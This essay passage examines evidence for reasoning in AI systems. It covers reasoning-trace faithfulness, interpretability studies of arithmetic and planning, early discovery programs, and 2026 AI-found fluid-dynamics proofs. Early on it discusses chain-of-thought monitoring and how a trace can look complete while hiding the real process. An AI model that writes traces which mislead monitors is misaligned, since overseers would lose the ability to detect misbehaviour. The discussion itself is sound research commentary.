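The argument about fixed calculation is correct, but it doesn't establish how hard a problem has to be before a model needs to write out steps. The AISI results suggest that this threshold is rising quickly. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without written steps would get the lowest level of evidence under this scheme, however good its internal process was. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can happen internally, so they would have to say that grading traces can't show whether such a model is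 reasoning.

A smaller suggestion in the same paper is to cut the reasoning trace off at different lengths and measure how often the model is right at each. This may turn out to be more useful here than the grading. If a model gets 90% of a set of problems right with a full trace and 85% with none, the traces can account for very few of its correct answers. If it gets only 5% right with none, the model needs the trace to solve most of the problems, and an examiner has a much better reason to read it.

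Faithfulness may also improve with training, as Nwadike and colleagues hope. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing traces that carry more information about the output that follows. The traces became more consistent with the outputs, and unsafe replies became easier to predict from the traces. This is useful even if traces remain incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. But a trace that predicts the answer well may not show how the system reached it. The box that sends its sums to a clerk could print flawless working every time, and a reader could predict the answer perfectly from that working.

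## What the inside of a network shows about its correct answers

Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether its answer depends on those words. Researchers who have the model's parameters can make similar edits to its *activations*, the numbers the network calculates between the question and the answer. The small units that produce these numbers are called *neurons*. The parameters stay the same after training, but the activations change with every input, so any working-out the model does without writing has to take place in the activations.

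### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such edits in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model receives the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might just have learned that "Austin" tends to follow sentences like this one. The researchers tested the two-step explanation as follows:

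1. They looked for *features*, patterns of activation that appear when a text concerns one particular thing, and found a group of features for Texas.
2. They reasoned that if the answer depends on these features, replacing them with features for another state should produce that state's capital.
3. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland.
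4. The model answered "Sacramento".

The text still mentioned Dallas, so a model that only associated Dallas with Austin should not have named the capital of California. But the researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin working alongside the route through Texas, so the answer "Austin" came from both reasoning and association.

### Why reading information out is weaker evidence

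Looking for information inside a network is easier than testing whether the network uses it. Researchers often look with a *probe*, a simple formula they fit to the network's activations to predict some quantity. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network's answer may not depend on that information.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a clear example. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find one digit of a number in another base. The inputs are the number, the base and the position of the digit, counting from 0 on the right. For 255 in base 16 at position 1, the textbook method has four steps:

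1. Raise the base to the power of the position: 16¹ = 16.
2. Divide the number by the result: 255 ÷ 16 = 15.94.
3. Drop the fraction, which leaves 15.
4. Divide by the base and keep the remainder, which is again 15.

The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data. Probes could also recover the textbook method's intermediate results from the activations at the place where the network takes in the digit's position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 1.00 for the power and 0.96 for the quotient. With only these results, a reader would naturally conclude that the networks followed the textbook method.

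Darade and Thorat then used *patching*, which copies activations from a run on one problem into a run on another. They replaced only what the answer-writing part of the network receives from that place. If that part receives the quotient, which depends on the number, copying from a problem with a different number should change the answer. It never did, and neither did copying from a problem with a different base. When the other problem differed only in the digit's position, the network gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carried the position but no usable information about the number or the base.

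The information the probes found was present, but the network did not use it from the place they probed to produce its answer. Untrained networks with random parameters also contained much of the same information, in some cases almost as clearly. A network that mixes its inputs in enough different ways will contain many quantities that can be calculated from those inputs, whether or not later parts of the network use them.

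Darade and Thorat's patching shows that the networks don't pass the textbook's intermediate results along this route. A further search found that the number, base and position mostly travel separately and combine close to the output. It did not show how they combine, so Darade and Thorat don't know what method the networks use instead.

### Adding by rotation

Researchers have worked out the whole method a network uses for *modular addition*, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock.

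Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network had learned to place each number on a circle and add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* × cos *wb* − sin *wa* × sin *wb*

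sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* × cos *wb* + cos *wa* × sin *wb*

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. On an ordinary clock *w* is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The calculation for 10 + 3 is:

| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 10, at 300° | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 3, at 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Their sum, from the identities | 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 | −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

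A cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 belong to the angle 30°, which is one o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point and outputs the answer with the highest score. One o'clock scores 1, its neighbours score 0.87, and seven o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a slight inaccuracy could put one of them ahead. The network avoids this by using five circles with the numbers in a different order on each. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total, and the next number up would score about −2, because the two are far apart on most of the circles.

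Nanda and colleagues first noticed repeating patterns in the activations, which suggested circles but did not prove that the network used them. The network did no better than guessing when they removed the five circles' contributions from the output, and its error fell by 70% when they removed everything else instead. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

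The network gave correct answers long before it used this method, because it soon memorised all its training pairs. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the rotation method gradually took over, but performance on both the training pairs and new ones stayed about the same. Accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only when the memorised answers faded. For thousands of passes, then, the network gave the same correct answers to the training pairs while its way of producing them changed. Nanda and colleagues detected the change by removing the five circles, which disrupts calculated answers but leaves memorised ones intact.

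*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 study, finds the same structure in a simpler kind of network. It uses theory and experiments to explain how two-layer networks that start from random parameters come to use circles.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can arrange numbers in circles without adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some used the rotation method, which the researchers call the Clock. Others were just as accurate but used a different method, called the Pizza.

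The Pizza method finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the same direction from the centre as the midpoint between 12 and 1. The midpoint between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 1 on a clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on another line, which runs from 1 to 7. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line is closest to the midpoint, as if the clock were a pizza and each sum had its own pair of opposite slices.

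This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the method gives no way to distinguish their sums. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network made up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with six.

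The method could be identified from the scores behind the final answers, though not from the answers themselves. A Pizza network gives a correct answer a lower score when its midpoint is near the centre, so the score depends on the gap between the two numbers. In theory, a Clock network's score does not depend on that gap. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means that the score depends entirely on the gap, and found 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

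Which of the two methods a network used depended on details of its design, such as its width and how much it used *attention*, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of the input. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the figure for deeper networks was between 6% and 12%. Most of the networks therefore worked differently from Nanda's, using lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

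In Pylyshyn's terms, a Clock network and a Pizza network with the same accuracy are weakly but not strongly equivalent. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead proposes that the different networks implement one abstract algorithm. The two views are compatible if they describe the procedure at different levels of detail. Levesque similarly counted two very different ways of multiplying as multiplication.

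### Many partial rules

General language models, which learn arithmetic along with everything else, seem to use less tidy methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, mainly Llama3-8B. To find which components mattered, they gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much less likely the model became to answer 158. For each kind of arithmetic, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or about 1.5% of the layer, accounted for most of the model's performance.

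The researchers could describe 91% of these neurons with simple rules. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Another rule might apply whenever the first number is even. Each rule adds a little to the score of the right answer, and the model answers correctly when enough rules add to that score.

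To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems that the rule covered, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on problems it didn't cover. The fall was partial because the other rules still favoured the right answer. The researchers concluded that the model used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

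Partial rules can still combine into a sound method. Suppose one rule places 226 − 68 between 150 and 179, a second gives its last digit as 8, and a third gives its remainder when divided by 3 as 2. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. A calculator that used these three kinds of rule would never make a mistake, provided it always had the right range of 30 numbers. The better evidence against Llama3-8B's method is that some neurons failed to respond to problems their rule should have covered, and that the model got some problems wrong. Surprisingly, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

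Nikankin and colleagues note that they chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the model. Llama3-8B also reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method needs. They expect that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. Some networks learn a complete procedure for addition. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports fully verifying how a transformer adds whole numbers. When the researchers put this network into a larger one and trained the combined network to subtract as well, it made extensive use of the parts that did addition.

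Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a rival account of general models. In three medium-sized language models, they found numbers arranged along a helix, a coiled-spring shape, and they propose that the models add by a version of the Clock method. Their interventions suggest that addition and subtraction depend on the helix. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that an earlier study of similar repeating patterns gave only a partial explanation.

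The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 8 looks like a separate rule on its own, but it could also be one point on a circle of last digits. Successful interventions support both accounts, so another of the same kind won't decide between them. A better test would be an intervention for which the two accounts predict different answers.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

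Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two main paths. One path estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gives a total ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is valid, but it isn't the one the model used, since the researchers found the same two paths when it did the sum in this conversation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add separately, so its explanation need not match its method.

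Although the explanation was wrong, the method was more general than the answer 95 alone could show. Like the user of Levesque's Book B, the model has memorised the sums of single digits, but it uses them even when nobody has asked for a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the publication year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

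Internal evidence can also reveal more sophisticated processing than a sceptic would expect. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words that led up to the rhyme. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance rather than finding it only at the end of the line. In a sample of 25 poems, when researchers switched on features for a different final word, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

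### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the paths of planets. Its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to rely on these quantities.

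They trained the model a little further on examples of the forces and looked at how it filled in the rest, without examining its activations. A model that already organised its predictions around masses and distances should need few examples to get the forces right. This model predicted the forces poorly, and software that searched for formulas to fit its predictions found only nonsensical ones. In one set of solar systems, the force seemed to be proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is one of the masses, so distance made no difference. Each of the other four sets gave a different formula. The same software found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the software did not cause the failure.

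This is good evidence that the model had not learned a general rule for force, but it doesn't show that its orbit predictions came from a poor shortcut. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits very accurately as ellipses before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which makes Kepler's description especially accurate in their simulations.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the model and found a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training nothing in the model indicated which intervals were next to each other. The model learned this only roughly, and a probe for position scored 0.86 out of 1. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that represents position this poorly can't calculate distances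 well, let alone a force that depends on them.

They then trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added during training. These networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the researchers also limited the networks to the most recent positions, they found representations of Newton's forces instead. Changing how much of the past the network could use was enough to change its method, much as small design changes determined whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza.

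The Newtonian result is less surprising than it may sound. For positions at short, equal intervals of time, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) ÷ (interval)²

A network that accurately predicts a planet's next position from only its current and previous positions has done something close to calculating the planet's acceleration, which is the force on it divided by its mass. Liu and colleagues limited the input because they knew that Newton's equations need only the recent past. Their experiment shows that a general-purpose network can learn the expected structure, but limiting the input made that structure much easier to find.

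### Two networks, one skull

Vafa's group found the hidden difference by giving the model a new task. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found one between two small image networks by changing the networks themselves. Both networks produce the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input.

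The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. The researchers trained the second network in the conventional way to copy the first one's picture of a skull, and the two pictures looked identical. But the first network built both sides of the skull from largely the same calculations, while the second assembled them from separate pieces, and its picture became symmetrical only in the last layer.

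Changing one parameter at a time showed how the two networks differed. In the first network, one change altered the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. The result was usually still a recognisable skull, and usually symmetrical. In the second network, such changes produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's skull an "imposter".

The two networks resemble Block's Aunt Bertha and the machine that matches her replies, except that both networks exist and anyone can inspect them. Nobody could tell them apart by asking about points in the picture. Kumar and colleagues think the difference would matter if a network had to learn something new, because a network that represents symmetry once could reuse that representation to draw other faces.

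The comparison was uneven, though. Picbreeder's users kept choosing among variations of earlier pictures, which favoured networks in which small changes gave attractive results. The conventional training rewarded only an exact copy. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect match in outputs doesn't guarantee good internal organisation, but it leaves open whether conventional training can produce it, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

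They suspect that language models have the same fault, but their evidence is weaker. In one example, OpenAI's older model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. This suggests separate procedures for different objects, although six trials are very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one addition feature for both sums and journal references, which is evidence against separate procedures, at least for addition in that model.

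### When the tests themselves mislead

An intervention can change an answer exactly as an explanation predicts even when the explanation is wrong. *Parasite Features* (2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately silly hypothesis, that a language model uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. The study found features that passed a causal test for this rule, but the altered activations were affecting the output through a *spurious pathway*, one unrelated to the rule.

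The same thing happened with a more sensible hypothesis. The sum of 27 and 64 is 91, and the school method carries a 1 from the last digits. If a model has a feature for the carried 1, switching it off should change the answer to 81. An earlier benchmark had treated such a feature as plausible, but *Parasite Features* classifies it as spurious. An explanation of a network, like the network itself, can therefore be right about the output for the wrong reason.

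Researchers can reduce this risk by also predicting which alterations should have *no* effect. Darade and Thorat's conclusion is convincing largely because swapping the number or the base changed nothing. Nikankin and colleagues similarly checked each rule against problems it did not cover.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes two attempts to alter how a model carries digits by changing its activations. Neither supported a simple account of carrying, but the paper cautions that the network may still have information about the carry. The interventions may have targeted the wrong place, or the information may be spread over many places.

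Even successful explanations usually cover only a small part of a large model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are a biased sample of successes. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that they traced paths through a "replacement model", which approximates parts of Claude with components that are easier to interpret, rather than through Claude itself. These paths are only hypotheses until interventions on the original model support them, so the swaps to Sacramento and 1998 are stronger evidence than the diagrams.

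### Judging a known procedure

Two people could agree on every detail of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and still disagree about whether the process is intelligent. One might say the model just combines a memorised table with a rough guess. The other might reply that people who are good at mental arithmetic also estimate the total and work out the last digit separately.

More experiments on the sum would not settle their disagreement. An experiment could show that the model estimates badly with larger numbers, or that it uses the same features for dates and prices. Either finding might change someone's mind, but only if that person already had a view about whether accuracy or wide use matters more. Block's argument doesn't settle it either, because his machine stores a reply for every whole conversation, while Claude stores sums of single digits and combines them with an estimate.

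## New discoveries and machine-checked proofs

Most of the test questions so far had answers somebody already knew. If a program proves a theorem nobody had proved before, no programmer can have stored the proof in advance. This rules out the simplest explanation of a correct output that doesn't involve intelligence, but others remain possible. People may have supplied the decisive idea or picked out the data that mattered, or the program may have made so many attempts that one worked.

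### A short proof about isosceles triangles

In the late 1950s, Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues at IBM wrote a program that proved theorems of school geometry. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backward from the theorem. It also had a diagram, stored as coordinates, and dropped any subgoal that was false in the diagram. For example, it would not try to prove that two lines were equal if one was plainly longer.

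The program's most famous proof is about a triangle ABC in which the sides AB and AC are equal. The theorem states that the angles at B and C are then equal too. Schoolbooks usually prove this by drawing a line from A to the middle of BC and comparing the two halves. The short proof needs no extra line:

1. Two angles are equal if they are matching angles in two *congruent* triangles, which have the same shape and size.
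2. Compare triangle ABC with triangle ACB, which is the same triangle with its corners named in a different order.
3. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A equals itself.
4. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent. The angle at B matches the angle at C.

Pappus of Alexandria had used this proof about 1,600 years earlier, but nobody gave it to the program. According to Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979), Marvin Minsky had already found it in 1956 by working through on paper the rules such a program might follow. The rules led to the proof whether a person or a computer carried them out.

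People admire the proof because they see one triangle and have to think of treating it as two. Margaret Boden pointed out in *The Creative Mind* (1990) that the program did not represent picking a triangle up and turning it over. It handled triangles as lists of three letters, so ABC and ACB were already different. The step that takes imagination for a person was therefore routine for the program. The proof was new to its programmers, which rules out copying, but its elegance is little evidence of how difficult it was for the program to find.

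### AM and the language it was written in

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, looked for interesting ideas instead of proofs. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics for making new concepts and judging how interesting they were. From these it arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

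One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases. Once it had the concept of a divisor, it looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and those with exactly three are the squares of primes (4, 9, 25 and so on).

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether the published account of Lenat's program supported the impression that it showed mathematical curiosity. They argued that Lenat's descriptions of the program were inconsistent, and that some important discoveries seemed to need heuristics he had not listed. A program's discovery is not very surprising if the programmer wrote a rule with that discovery in mind, and readers could not tell how often this had happened without the full set of rules.

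Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They put most of the difficulties down to miscommunication, but admitted that the thesis had left out some heuristics. They also offered a new explanation of AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing those programs slightly. One program tested whether two lists were equal by checking two things:

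- the first items of the lists are equal;
- the rest of the first list equals the rest of the second, by this same test.

If AM deletes the first check, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length. The lists (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*x*, *y*, *z*) now pass, and "having the same length" is close to the idea of a number. Small random deletions often produced mathematics in Lisp because the language was based on mathematical functions. In many other programming languages, they would have produced nonsense. As AM's definitions grew longer, small changes no longer produced anything useful, and AM stopped making discoveries.

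Lenat and Brown's reply damages AM more than the criticism does, but it is also more interesting. AM did find concepts that Lenat had not stored. But part of the credit belongs to Lisp's designers, who, without having AM in mind, created a language in which many good mathematical ideas are one small change apart.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, a family of programs by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, looked for laws in tables of numbers. It calculated the ratio of two quantities when they rose together and their product when one rose as the other fell. If a result stayed constant, BACON reported it as a law.

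Given each planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and the time it takes to go round, *P*, these rules lead to Kepler's third law. With distances measured against the Earth's and times in years, the steps are:

| Quantity | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter | What BACON does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.39 | 1 | 5.20 | |
| *P* | 0.24 | 1 | 11.86 | Both rise, so it tries *D* ÷ *P* |
| *D* ÷ *P* | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 | This falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies them |
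| *D*² ÷ *P* | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 | This rises as *D* ÷ *P* falls, so it multiplies them |
| *D*³ ÷ *P*² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | The result is constant, so it stops |

Johannes Kepler published this law in 1619, ten years after his first two. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that BACON had skipped the hard part of Kepler's work. Kepler had to discover which facts about the planets were worth comparing, and he spent years on other ideas, such as fitting the orbits around nested geometric solids. BACON received two columns of numbers from people who already knew that a law related the two.

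Counting the possible laws shows how little was left to do. If the law has to combine powers of *D* and *P* no higher than the third, there are only 14 possibilities, and a program could try them all without heuristics. If Kepler had instead written down 20 facts about each planet, in 20 columns, there would be 190 pairs of columns and 2,660 possible laws, which a computer could still try easily. These counts don't include the difficult part, which is deciding what to measure and put in the columns.

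Simon answered partly with an experiment. In 1990 he and Yulin Qin reported giving students the same two columns without telling them what the numbers meant, and some found the law in a single session. This supports the claim that BACON's rules resemble what people do with such a table. It also supports Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, because finding the law in the table can't be what made Kepler's discovery difficult if some students can do it in one session.

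All three programs produced correct results that nobody had stored in them, but people had made each problem much easier beforehand. In Block's chess example, all the skill came from the two grandmasters. The contribution of Lisp's designers or BACON's programmers is harder to separate from the program's own. One way to measure it is to vary what people supplied, as examiners vary a problem. Researchers could rewrite AM in another language, or give BACON a table with irrelevant columns, and count how many discoveries the program still makes.

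### What a proof checker certifies

When a new result is a mathematical proof, a program called a *proof checker* can test whether it is correct. Most of the 2026 results used Lean, a proof checker with a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to follow. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks every step against fixed rules. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a fault.

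The formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negatives, so by convention 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean would therefore correctly accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of 0, although this is false in ordinary arithmetic. People still have to read the definitions and the statement, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

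Unlike Wang's theorem prover, a proof checker doesn't need to find a proof. It will accept a valid proof whether a mathematician spent ten years on it, a student copied it from a journal, or a program put it together by trying steps at random. A proof that passes is like a reasoning trace that is certain to be valid, but it may not resemble the reasoning that found it. Mathematicians routinely omit from their papers the failed attempts and guesses that led them to a proof.

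### Ten thousand agents and a swirling fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, even if the only outside force on the fluid is smooth. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin, spinning faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. The proof passed verification by the proof checker Lean, which Scientific American says "all but guarantees its correctness".

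OpenAI also described how the work was done. It used *agents*, copies of a language model that could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. Its account lets us divide up the work:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problems | OpenAI's researchers, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems |
| Deciding whether to look for a proof or a disproof | Nobody: researchers gave each version to a separate group of agents |
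| Solving a similar problem for fluids without friction | Nearly 100 agents, in about 50 hours |
| Deciding to concentrate on Navier–Stokes | Researchers, once they had seen that solution |
| Passing useful ideas between groups | Researchers, who had OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, summarise each group's results |
| Finding the proof | A group of about 10,000 agents, within 88 hours of the start |
| Writing the Lean version | The model GPT-6 Astra, in another 17 hours |

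If all 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Even with that much effort, the agents can't have tried everything. They wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. If their vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, that would be enough to write out every possible sequence of two tokens, but less than a thousandth of the sequences of three. A research proof runs to many thousands of tokens. The agents must have been extremely selective about what to try, and Newell and Simon thought the purpose of intelligence was to make search selective in this way.

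A large search with good guidance is still a possible explanation, and it makes the result weaker evidence about any single agent. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents, working alone, had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

and a proof checker would pick out the winner. These agents pooled their ideas, so the calculation doesn't describe them exactly. But it shows why a report of a discovery should include the number of attempts, just as a report of a test score should include the number of questions. The solution for frictionless fluids is more impressive in this respect, because it took at most 5,000 agent-hours, or about seven months for one agent.

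There is also far more evidence about the process than anyone could read. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading the 130 billion tokens nonstop would take more than 700 years. Researchers could search this record for the point where the main idea first appears, and check whether it came from a paper, another agent or a prompt. OpenAI's account doesn't discuss where the idea came from, which matters a great deal for the dispute over credit.

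### Who should get the credit?

Before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working privately on related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. According to Scientific American, they took up an approach of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and used language models to work through the possibilities. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can also blow up under a smooth outside force.

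Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning what method he and Alpöge were using. He points out that hardly anyone else was approaching the prize problem through an outside force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would choose that route within days. He also says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it. It says it heard only a rumour, whose source it recognised later, and that it gave the agents every version of the problem, including those with an outside force. Its own solution of the Euler equations has no such force, and it says the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the version with a force. It also says that anonymised data from their use of its products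 is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's sessions with its coding tool, and that he got no answer about training.

Giving every version to a different group is a good answer to Buckmaster's doubt about the route, since nobody had to choose it. It doesn't settle what the model had learned in training, which outsiders can't check. But the dispute matters less to the question of process than to the question of priority. If Buckmaster's suspicion were right, the agents would have started with ideas for a frictionless fluid and would still have had to deal with friction, which tends to smooth the motion out. If OpenAI is right, the agents could still have read the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in their copy of the internet. Nobody disputes that the rumour set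 off the effort, and even a vague report that a problem has been solved is a hint that it is worth working on.

Either way, the agents built on other people's work. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg considers this a key part of the explanation, and writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that the models have taken in the whole of past mathematics, which no human mathematician can do. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, goes further and argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in a model's good new idea. He cites the credit Buckmaster gave to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as support.

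A process can be intelligent even if it reuses existing ideas, as mathematicians do. A result is stronger evidence of intelligence the further it goes beyond the ideas it draws on. Experts can judge this for a single theorem, but it is harder when the system was trained on far more papers than they have read, because a step that seems new to them may come from an obscure paper.

### Frictionless fluids and other counterexamples

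People and models divided the work differently in the two solutions of the Euler equations. Buckmaster and Alpöge started from a method devised by people, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already used to produce blow-ups with a rough outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year using language models to extend the method to a smooth force. A model wrote the first version of their Euler proof, which Buckmaster calls the most horrendous he has ever read. The proof passed Lean's check a week after the breakthrough, and the two then worked around the clock to understand it.

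This proof is evidence that models can help take a known method further than its inventors did. It can't show what a model would have done alone, because people supplied the method and directed the work.

OpenAI's agents solved the version without an outside force, which OpenAI says surprised its researchers. Its account doesn't mention people supplying a method for this problem. Human steering is therefore a less likely explanation here than in the Navier–Stokes work, where researchers gave the agents the Euler solution and passed ideas between groups.

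Luck over a huge number of attempts is also a less likely explanation, because only about 100 agents worked on the problem. But it was one of a set of problems that OpenAI tried, which made a lucky success more likely. Reuse of published ideas remains a likely explanation, because the agents could look up earlier work on the equations.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), that models had settled nearly all of the most famous problems they had solved by finding counterexamples. One of his examples was OpenAI's construction of the first non-sofic group, an object that group theorists had long wanted to find or rule out. The Navier–Stokes proof of September also fits this pattern, since it exhibits a fluid that breaks down. A counterexample is a single object that a solver can find by any means and check afterwards, so a wide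 search explains these results more naturally than it would explain a new theory.

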